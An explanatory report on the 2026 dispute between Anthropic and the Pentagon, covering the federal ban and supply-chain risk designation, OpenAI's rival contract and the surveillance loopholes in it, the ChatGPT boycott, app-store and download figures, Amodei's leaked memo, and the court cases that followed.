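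At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

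Hegseth followed on X a little over an hour later, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The post contained three decisions:

- The Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- No contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, "effective immediately".
- Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while it moved to another supplier.

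Read literally, the ban on contractors went well beyond military work. The District Court noted, for example, that a company could not have used Claude for its customer service chatbot and remained a defence contractor. Amazon, which ran Claude on its top-secret cloud for the government, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Neither post restricted the public's use of Claude, and Americans could still download the app.

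### What had legal force that day

Trump cited no statute in his post, but agencies treated it as an order and began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

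Hegseth had not yet made the designation. He said in his post that he was "directing" the Pentagon to make it, but the law first required him to consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Pentagon regulations also called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation is dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day.

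Few people outside the government could have known this on the Friday evening. *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), for instance, criticised the "decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk" as though the administration had already carried it out.

The ban on contractors had the weakest legal basis. The supply-chain law covers certain national security systems and does not let the defence secretary forbid contractors to deal with a company outside those systems. At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer knew of no statute that authorised the ban and agreed that Hegseth's sentence had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The court later ruled that it was nevertheless an agency action, and that it was unlawful. In February, though, contractors had only Hegseth's statement that the decision was final. Many began to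 review their use of Claude, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with doubts about the consequences of working with it.

Neither post said that the $200 million agreement was over, and Michael and Amodei kept exchanging contract drafts until 4 March. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post.

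## OpenAI's Pentagon deal and the users who left ChatGPT

Late on Friday 27 February, Altman announced on X an agreement that opened the Pentagon's classified networks to OpenAI's models. Earlier that day he had publicly backed Anthropic for standing firm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, Kahn reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026).

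Altman wrote that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These terms sounded much like the two red lines for which the government had just punished Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

Either the Pentagon had given OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, or OpenAI had accepted less than Anthropic wanted. On Saturday Altman took questions on X and said OpenAI's terms differed from the ones Anthropic had rejected, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. He conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", but said it was meant to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. By then the United States and Israel had begun airstrikes on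 Iran, less than a day after Altman announced the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

### OpenAI's red lines and safeguards

OpenAI published part of the contract that Saturday. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. Anthropic had set the first two limits but not the third.

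OpenAI planned to enforce these limits mainly by controlling how its models run. The models stay on cloud servers, so the Pentagon gets no copies to install in drones or other equipment. OpenAI also runs a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, which are programs that check each request and refuse any that seems to cross a red line. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers help improve the system. If the government broke the contract, OpenAI could end it. Altman said the company would switch off its models in that case, but would not do so over a disagreement with a lawful military decision.

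OpenAI claimed that all this gave its deal more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, argued that Anthropic had removed some of the usual safeguards from its military models and so had to rely on its usage policy. Her argument has some merit, since Anthropic could neither see the military's prompts nor switch Claude off. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, also argues that OpenAI's technical control may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the explicit bans Anthropic wanted.

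The cloud-only rule is a weaker barrier than OpenAI suggested. The company said it was confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons, because these need a model on board. That is true of a drone that must keep working when its signal is jammed. But a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server, and a model in the cloud can help choose targets for any kind of strike.

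Contract papers released in September 2026 also raised doubts about the safety stack. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon later said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported these denials in full.

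The released copy of the 27 February amendment doesn't show whether it includes the phrase, because the government blacked out the passage where the phrase would have appeared. The government also blacked out an entire section titled "System Oversight", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The legible parts confirm that OpenAI would send engineers to work with the military, including in "warfighting support settings".

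### Why critics thought the terms weaker

OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic refused. The limits that followed mostly restated existing rules. The contract barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes that policy itself. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the laws and orders it listed. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly called the added restrictions "window dressing".

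The main gap concerned data that the government buys. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes New York Times reporting that Michael asked Anthropic on the Friday afternoon to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. Hegseth ended the talks shortly afterwards. Michael gave a similar account in a post that Sunday, saying that Anthropic had wanted to keep the Pentagon from using public databases.

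OpenAI's first text contained no such promise. It protected "private information", and the government could argue that records anyone can buy are not private. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data in bulk and did not think it needed a warrant. OpenAI's contract cited Executive Order 12333 as one of its protections. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, the military and intelligence agencies buy such data under that order.

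OpenAI's executives answered this badly at first. Mulligan wrongly said that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the agreement did not permit it but could not name the clause. Mulligan then conceded that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", but insisted that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance.

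OpenAI had a better answer to the worry that the government might loosen the rules later. It said the contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so its models would have to meet those standards even if the rules changed. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought this seemed to hold for surveillance law but not for the Pentagon's policy on weapons. The published text supports Bullock, because it dates the directive that requires the military to test autonomous systems to January 2023, but the clause on human control mentions only an undated "Department policy".

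The safety stack could in theory make up for weak contract wording, since OpenAI might block a request that the contract allows. Tillipman asked which provision would prevail if OpenAI blocked a lawful use, and the company had not published the language needed to answer this. Transformer also doubted that OpenAI would resist if the Pentagon told it to remove a safeguard. Altman admitted he worried that a dispute over what was legal could end with OpenAI itself labelled a supply-chain risk.

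Judging by the text of 28 February, the critics were right about surveillance, because OpenAI's wording left open a use that Anthropic had sought to rule out. OpenAI could probably detect misuse better than Anthropic could, but this helps only if the contract treats that use as misuse.

### The amendment of 2 March

Within three days, Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman told employees in a message he later posted on X that OpenAI should not have rushed the deal out on Friday. "We were genuinely trying to de-escalate things," he wrote, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy."

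The new language barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said the Pentagon understood this to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. The two sides had not formally signed the changes when Axios reported them.

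The added language closed much of the gap over purchased data and gave OpenAI something close to the promise that Anthropic had reportedly asked for on Friday. A Pentagon official told Axios that it proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of pursuing "personal vendettas". But it is hard to see why a similar request was unacceptable on Friday if the Pentagon could accept explicit wording on commercial data on Monday, though the qualifiers in that wording may be part of the reason.

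Critics next objected to the qualifiers "intentionally" and "deliberate". The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the government has for years described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental to spying on foreigners. A ban on intentional surveillance might not cover that practice. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

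Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, did not believe that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so his opinion carries somewhat less weight. But OpenAI's page describes the exclusion separately from the new contract language, as something the Pentagon "affirmed". Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that only releasing the contract could settle the question. OpenAI has said that government rules prevent its release because the contract covers a classified system.

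### The $200 million

OpenAI did not take over Anthropic's Pentagon contract, because it already had its own with the same $200 million ceiling. News reports often give that figure as the value of OpenAI's deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, wrote that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic on a Pentagon deal worth up to that amount.

OpenAI's Pentagon contract dates from June 2025, and the company announced the contract's maximum value in *Introducing OpenAI for Government*. Papers released to The Intercept show that the agreement of 27 February 2026 amended that contract.

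The ceiling is also a poor guide to what OpenAI was earning. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998, about 1% of the ceiling, when it made the award, and the total was still about $2.0 million in a record last updated on 31 March 2026, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. OpenAI told a questioner on X that the new deal was worth "a few million $", against more than $20 billion in revenue. The public record is more consistent with a few million dollars than with a nine-figure sum, although it may omit money for classified work.

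### The calls to quit ChatGPT

After the deal, users with no obvious organiser spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, along with guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. One post read, "You're now training a war machine," according to the Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*. People covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with critical chalk graffiti, and protesters gathered in the city on 3 March, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*.

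The organised campaign QuitGPT began before the deal. It was already gaining momentum online by early February, as Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that a loose coalition of activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The Brockmans gave this money themselves, and OpenAI has not donated to such funds, as Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) points out.

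QuitGPT also objected to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out Trump's deportations, using a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés. It accused ChatGPT of worsening mental-health crises by encouraging dependence, according to Futurism. After the Pentagon deal, the campaign's organisers demanded that OpenAI not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons, and that its executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds.

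It's hard to say how many people QuitGPT persuaded to leave. In February the campaign claimed 700,000 commitments on its site, while organisers reported just over 17,000 sign-ups, according to Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC*. QuitGPT counted people as having taken action if they had shared its message on social media, even if they had no account to cancel, which probably explains the larger figure.

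The organisers later claimed that four and a half million people had joined through social media and a petition. They made the claim in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information. The interview's introduction misreported this as more than four million people cancelling subscriptions. The organisers estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, a number Psst.org did not verify. At $20 a month, the usual price of ChatGPT's basic paid plan, 200,000 subscriptions would bring in $48 million a year, about a quarter of 1% of OpenAI's revenue.

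### How far ChatGPT's numbers moved

The best independent evidence comes from Lee's post for Sensor Tower, which gives estimates of day-over-day changes for ChatGPT's app. The review figures are for Apple's store, and the others are for the United States.

| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March | Monday 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls | – | +295% | – | – |
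| One-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% | +480% |
| Downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | – |
| Daily active users | – | −13% | −5% | – |

The rise in uninstalls lasted beyond Saturday. From 28 February to 3 March, the average number of daily ChatGPT uninstalls in the US was three times that of the previous 30 days.

The deal explains the rise in uninstalls much better than the earlier QuitGPT boycott campaign does. Uninstalls tripled after OpenAI signed, compared with the 30 days from 28 January to 27 February, which already included most of QuitGPT's first month. However, the war with Iran began on the same Saturday and may have made a military contract look worse to some users than it otherwise would have.

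Lee also writes that ChatGPT had "only averaged a 9% DoD uninstall rate" over those 30 days. DoD means day-over-day, so the 9% is the average change in the number of uninstalls from one day to the next. It is not the share of users who deleted the app each day. At that rate, ChatGPT would have lost 94% of its users in a month.

Even as a daily change, the 9% doesn't describe steady growth, because uninstalls growing at that rate would have multiplied thirteenfold in 30 days. The average of daily percentage changes is positive even when a number rises and then falls back to where it started. If an app has 100 uninstalls one day, 150 the next and then 100 again, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8%.

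The reports that repeat Lee's percentages give no absolute number of uninstalls either. Ekpotu (2026) nevertheless wrote in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* that OpenAI had lost "millions of its loyal customers in a single weekend" because of the deal. Even over all four days, Lee's percentages would amount to two million extra uninstalls only if Americans deleted ChatGPT 250,000 times on an ordinary day. That may be possible for such a large app, but nothing in Lee's post supports it. QuitGPT's organisers put the increase in uninstalls at almost 600%, twice Lee's figure, and named no source.

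Reviews are the only measure for which the actual numbers can be worked out. Lee reports more than 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday 2 March, up 480% from Sunday. The reported percentages imply about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. Saturday's 775% jump was therefore an increase of fewer than 400 reviews. Monday's increase was more than ten times as large, though the percentage was smaller. Review campaigns are also easy to organise, and an angry reviewer may go on using the app.

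Downloads fell much less than the separate daily changes suggest. Setting Thursday's level at 1, Sunday's was:

1.14 × 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94

ChatGPT's American downloads on Sunday were therefore about 6% below Thursday's. They were 17% below Friday's, but Friday was unusually high, with downloads up 14% in a day after rising by an average of 2% a day. Lee dates OpenAI's announcement to Saturday, but Altman posted it late on Friday, so most of Friday's rise must have come before the news.

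Much of the 13% drop in daily users on Saturday was probably due to the weekend, because many people use ChatGPT for work or study and fewer open it on a Saturday than on a Friday. Lee also reports that ChatGPT had only 2% fewer American daily users than a week earlier, on Monday 23 February. If Lee compared that day with Monday 2 March, the weekend didn't affect the 2% figure, and it is the best estimate of the loss. Visits to ChatGPT's website were down 17%, but Lee explicitly compares a Sunday with a Monday for that figure.

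Few people delete an app on a normal day, so uninstalls could triple while daily use barely fell. Some people who deleted ChatGPT may also have hardly used it, or kept using the website. The Guardian reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million users at the time, probably counted weekly, as OpenAI usually does. That total is worldwide, so Lee's American percentages can't be applied to it. But a loss of even 1% would have been nine million people, twice as many as QuitGPT later claimed to have reached by any means, including a shared post.

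## Claude at No. 1, 28 February to 9 March 2026

ChatGPT lost only a small part of its audience after the Pentagon deal, but Claude was small enough that a modest number of new users made a large difference. It rose from fourth on the US Top Free chart on 26 February to first on 28 February. According to Gold, Google searches for "Anthropic" reached their highest level since the company's founding. Admirers chalked messages such as "Thank you" on the pavement outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices.

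### The ranks from day to day

Axios and Lee both date Claude's first day at No. 1 to Saturday 28 February, while 9to5Mac's article on ChatGPT's return gives 1 March. Market Realist's *One AI app has taken over the no.1 spot on App Store* (2026) reports that Claude took the lead late on Saturday, so Saturday is correct in American time and the two dates are probably only hours apart. In winter, 7 p.m. on Saturday in New York is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, which many computer systems use for their records, so later changes would be dated Sunday. A tracking service that updates its ranks once a night would also first show the change on Sunday. 9to5Mac may have taken its later date from its own *Claude hits #1 on the App Store as users rally* (2026), which was published that Sunday.

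| Date | US App Store | US Google Play | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 28 February | Claude 1st, ChatGPT 2nd | – | – |
| Sunday 1 March | Claude 1st, ChatGPT 2nd, Gemini 3rd | – | – |
| Monday 2 March | Claude 1st, ChatGPT 2nd, Gemini 4th | Claude 4th or 5th | Claude 1st on German iPhones |
| Wednesday 4 March | – | Claude ahead of ChatGPT | – |
| About Thursday 5 March | Claude 1st | Claude 1st | Top AI app on iPhones in more than 20 countries |
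| Monday 9 March | ChatGPT 1st, Claude 2nd, Gemini 3rd | – | – |

Claude rose more slowly on Android. On Monday 2 March, Quiroz-Gutierrez found it fifth on Google Play in the United States, with ChatGPT second. Gold's article, published that evening or later, put Claude fourth and ChatGPT first. Live rankings change during the day, so both may be right. Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon* reported that Claude passed ChatGPT on Google Play on Wednesday. 9to5Google's *Claude hits one million daily signups, passing ChatGPT in Google Play Store* used Appfigures data to report that Claude was first in both American stores by about Thursday.

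Claude probably led on iPhones first because its users tend to use Apple devices. Estimates in *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April* (Ariel, 2026) imply that 55% of Claude's worldwide downloads in April came from the App Store, compared with 29% of ChatGPT's.

Knop reports that in Germany, Claude was first on iPhones from Monday, while ChatGPT stayed first on Google Play. Later that week, Anthropic said Claude had become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). This is a weaker claim than being No. 1, because the top AI app can still rank below shopping apps, games and banking apps. Twenty countries is also only about a ninth of Apple's 175 storefronts.

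### When Claude took the lead in downloads

The app-analytics firms agree about the chart, which anyone can look up, but not about the downloads behind it. This is which app each firm had ahead in US downloads:

| Firm | 28 February | 1 March | 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appfigures | Claude | Claude | Claude, 149,000 to 124,000 |
| Sensor Tower | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Claude |
| Apptopia | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | – |

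Claude led the App Store chart two days before it led Sensor Tower's download figures, probably because those figures include Android phones. *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports, citing Sensor Tower, that Claude was the most popular iPhone app from Saturday and the most popular app across all American phones on Monday.

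Appfigures is the exception. If its weekend figures covered only iPhones, all three firms would agree. If they covered both stores, Appfigures must have found a bigger lead for Claude on iPhones than the others did, or a smaller one for ChatGPT on Android. It could be right, because firms that rely on several past days of data tend to detect a sudden change in the lead too late. But the other two firms put ChatGPT ahead all weekend, and Claude was still behind it on Google Play on Monday. The only safe date for Claude's lead in total US downloads is therefore 2 March, when Appfigures and Sensor Tower both had it ahead. Appfigures estimated the margin that day at 20%.

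The firms also differ on how fast the downloads grew. Lee estimates that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday 27 February and another 51% on Saturday. Together that gives:

1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07

Claude's downloads on Saturday were about twice Thursday's. Some reports gave only the rise from Friday to Saturday. Knop, for example, wrote that downloads had risen by 51% "at times". Appfigures gives a higher figure of 88% for that one-day rise.

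By Lee's figures, ChatGPT's US downloads rose on Friday and fell on Saturday to about Thursday's level. Claude's downloads doubled between Thursday and Saturday but were still below ChatGPT's. So on Thursday, when Claude was already fourth on the iPhone chart, it must have had less than half as many downloads as ChatGPT across both stores.

An estimate from Similarweb suggests that the growth began before the government acted. Gold cites the firm's finding that Claude's daily downloads were twice as high that week as the week before. If downloads had stayed level until Thursday and then followed Lee's estimates, the week's average would have risen by only about 40%. The rest of the increase would have to come from the days up to Thursday, when Claude was climbing from below 20th to fourth. This is only a rough check, because it combines two firms' data and Similarweb may have counted more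 countries.

Lee estimates that Claude's worldwide downloads continued to grow, by an average of 17% a day on Sunday and Monday, while ChatGPT's fell 4% and then 3%.

### More than a million sign-ups a day

Anthropic's figure was much larger than any of these. Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's division for new experiments, posted on X that more than a million people were signing up for Claude every day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day*. That is almost seven times Appfigures' figure of 149,000 US downloads on 2 March.

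The two numbers can both be right, because Krieger's is worldwide and includes accounts that people open on the web.

Worldwide downloads probably account for a little over half of the million. In Ariel's estimates for February, which seem to cover all countries, Claude was getting at least 200,000 downloads a day before the break. Suppose these doubled by Saturday, as Lee's US figures did, and then grew 17% a day for two days:

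200,000 × 2.07 × 1.17² ≈ 570,000

This figure for 2 March is rough and relies on two firms' estimates, but it is in line with Ariel's estimate of 20 million Claude downloads in April, or about 670,000 a day.

At least 400,000 sign-ups a day would then have come from the web, and probably more, since some people who installed the app already had an account. This is plausible because many people use Claude for work at a computer. Sign-ups had also exceeded downloads in January. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 2 March that daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year. If they were close to a million by then, they had been close to 250,000 in January, when Ariel estimated only 63,000 downloads a day.

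Apptopia's estimate of 7.4 million Claude downloads in March, or about 240,000 a day, would change the split. If that is a worldwide total, it is far below Ariel's estimates, and the web would account for at least three-quarters of the million sign-ups. If it covers only the United States, it is well above Appfigures' count for 2 March. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the million figure, and the company did not break it down by country or device.

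Some commentators mistook the sign-ups for downloads. TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026) said that Claude's peak of about a million downloads a day "looks thin" next to ChatGPT's 55 million the month before, which also compares a day with a month. A million downloads a day would be 28 million in a 28-day month, more than half of ChatGPT's total. *Locked at the Top* (Ariel, 2026) puts ChatGPT at 51 million worldwide downloads in February, or 1.8 million a day. On the rough figure of 570,000 a day, Claude was getting about a third as many at the start of March.

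### Daily users and subscriptions

Claude's user numbers rose more slowly than its downloads, as one would expect, because most people using the app on any given day already had it. Lee estimates that Claude's US daily active users grew another 8% on Sunday, for a rise of 27% since Thursday, while ChatGPT's fell over the weekend. Lee also reports that US visits to Claude's website were 6% higher on Sunday than on the previous Monday. A comparison with the previous Sunday would probably have shown a larger rise, since many people use Claude for work.

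Similarweb put Claude's daily app users at 11.3 million on 2 March, while Gold cited a figure from the same firm that week of under 2 million. The larger number is probably worldwide and the smaller one American, since Gold's matching figure for ChatGPT, over 20 million, also looks far too low to be worldwide.

Even so, Similarweb's figure of 11.3 million daily Claude users is hard to reconcile with Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT's mobile audience was sixty times Claude's. Together they imply that about 680 million people opened the ChatGPT app every day, which is implausible when 900 million people used ChatGPT in a whole week, some of them only on the web. Either Similarweb's figure or Sensor Tower's ratio is too high, or "audience" in Lee's post means something other than daily users.

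Some of the new users paid for subscriptions. Lee estimates that Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, or 60% in two days, and takes this as a sign of commitment. Part of Saturday's rise may have come from renewals, because monthly subscriptions that began on 29, 30 or 31 January have no matching date in February and so renew on the 28th.

Anthropic said that paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, according to TechBriefly's *Claude overtakes ChatGPT as top free US App Store application* (2026). Anthropic also ran its Super Bowl campaign and released a new model in that period, so the figure is weak evidence of the dispute's effect. App subscriptions were still a small part of the company's revenue. In late February, Ariel expected the app to bring in about $11 million for the month after the stores' fees.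 Anthropic's total revenue was about $19 billion a year, or $1.6 billion a month, and about 80% of it came from businesses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

### The outage of 2 March

Claude failed for many users on the Monday it took the lead in downloads. Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC, early morning in New York, and most people who reported trouble could not log in, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026). The company put a fix in place at 15:25. It said at 16:37 that Claude was working again, according to The AI Track's *Claude AI Down Twice in 24 Hours as Demand Surge Strains Anthropic*, but at 16:50 it was investigating errors on its Opus 4.6 model.

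Downdetector, where people report faults, received more than 2,000 reports. The AI Track writes that the API, which connects businesses' own software to Claude, stayed up, although Anthropic had said during the outage that some API functions were failing.

Anthropic blamed the outage on "unprecedented demand for Claude over the last week", Gold reports. The login errors fit this explanation, because every new user has to log in. However, Anthropic also changed the product that day, giving free users a memory feature that lets Claude recall earlier conversations and had previously been limited to paying customers. Claude stayed in first place despite the outage and still had more US downloads than ChatGPT that day.

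### The Amodei memo

On Wednesday 4 March, The Information, a technology news site, published an internal memo by Dario Amodei. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) dates the memo to the previous Friday, and Amodei later said he had written it within a few hours of the Trump, Hegseth and OpenAI announcements. The memo was about 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder.

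In much of the memo, Amodei attacked OpenAI's contract. He estimated that for military uses, the kind of technical safeguards OpenAI relied on were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". A model can't tell whether a human will review its output before a weapon fires, or whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans. A user can often get round a refusal by lying to the model about the data.

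These are serious objections to OpenAI's claim that its safety stack would enforce the red lines. They also apply to any safeguards that Anthropic might train into Claude, so they support Amodei's view that the contract's wording mattered. Amodei also gave a new detail about the disagreement over purchased data. He wrote that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this "very suspicious".

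The parts of Amodei's leaked memo that caused trouble were about people. Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because, unlike Altman, it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons", according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026). Trump's post of 27 February gives some support to his claim of political hostility. But Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" from every AI supplier in January, so politics can't be the whole explanation.

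Nolan reports that several people who had sided with Anthropic criticised the memo, pointing out that many of the OpenAI employees it insulted had signed letters backing Anthropic's red lines. Apparently in reply, Altman said on Thursday that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

Albergotti (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* that the administration was furious, that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and that the memo encouraged officials to go through with the supply-chain risk designation. The dates don't fit the last claim well, because Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, a day before The Information published the memo, although officials could have seen a copy earlier. The leak is more likely to have damaged the talks. Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged their last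 contract drafts on the day the memo was published, and Axios reported that it had jeopardized the negotiations.

Amodei apologised for the memo's tone on Thursday 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the memo was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that Anthropic had not leaked it. He did not withdraw the memo's criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. He also described recent talks with the Pentagon as productive, but Michael then wrote on X that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic.

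Anthropic's investors had been pressing for a settlement. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the company had "an ego and diplomacy problem", The Decoder reports. But it had become harder for Amodei to compromise, since giving in to the Pentagon would alienate new customers who had come to Claude because he refused.

The memo had no visible effect on Claude's app store ranking. Claude passed ChatGPT on Google Play in the United States on the day of the leak, was first in both American stores around the time of the apology, and stayed first in the App Store for several more days.

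### ChatGPT's return on 9 March

ChatGPT regained first place in the US App Store on Monday 9 March, as 9to5Mac and TBPN Digest both reported that day. 9to5Mac listed Claude second and Gemini third. Claude had led for about nine days, since late on 28 February.

9to5Mac concluded from the change that the backlash against OpenAI was "short-lived", and TBPN Digest concluded that Claude's rise had followed the news cycle and was not a lasting shift in consumer behavior. The chart can't show that either is right, because Claude's downloads would have fallen once most interested people had the app, even if they all kept using it.

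The dispute was still in the news when ChatGPT returned to the top. Anthropic was by then suing over the designation, and that same day more than 30 people from the AI industry filed a brief supporting the company.

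## What became of the dispute, March to December 2026

On 9 March, the day ChatGPT regained first place, Anthropic sued the government in two courts. It needed two cases because Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and a different court reviews designations under each. By the end of September, Anthropic had won in San Francisco and lost in Washington, and the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude.

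### The formal designation

Some accounts date the formal notice to 4 March and others to 5 March. Anthropic received it by email on 4 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises an appeals court opinion. The Pentagon announced it the next day, O'Brien and Toropin reported.

The letter cited a 2010 law on national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252). Hegseth had signed the designation under that law on 3 March and made a second one the same day under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

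Both designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post on X, which had told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Amodei said the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. The arms maker Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look for other suppliers, but expected "minimal impacts".

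On 5 or 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. The order also applied to every defence contract. It went beyond the national security systems named in the 2010 law, but covered only work for the Pentagon.

A group of former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, called the designation a "category error" because such designations were meant to keep out foreign adversaries. In September, Anthropic was still the only American company with the designation, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

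### Judge Lin's injunction

Anthropic asked District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco to block Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. She blocked all three on 26 March, pending a final decision.

Lin's main reason was the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing people or companies for what they say. The Pentagon may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But in his memo justifying the designation, Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin called punishment for this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She wrote that the ban appeared "designed to punish" the company (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*). Lin also thought Anthropic was likely to win its claim that the government should have heard its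 side first.

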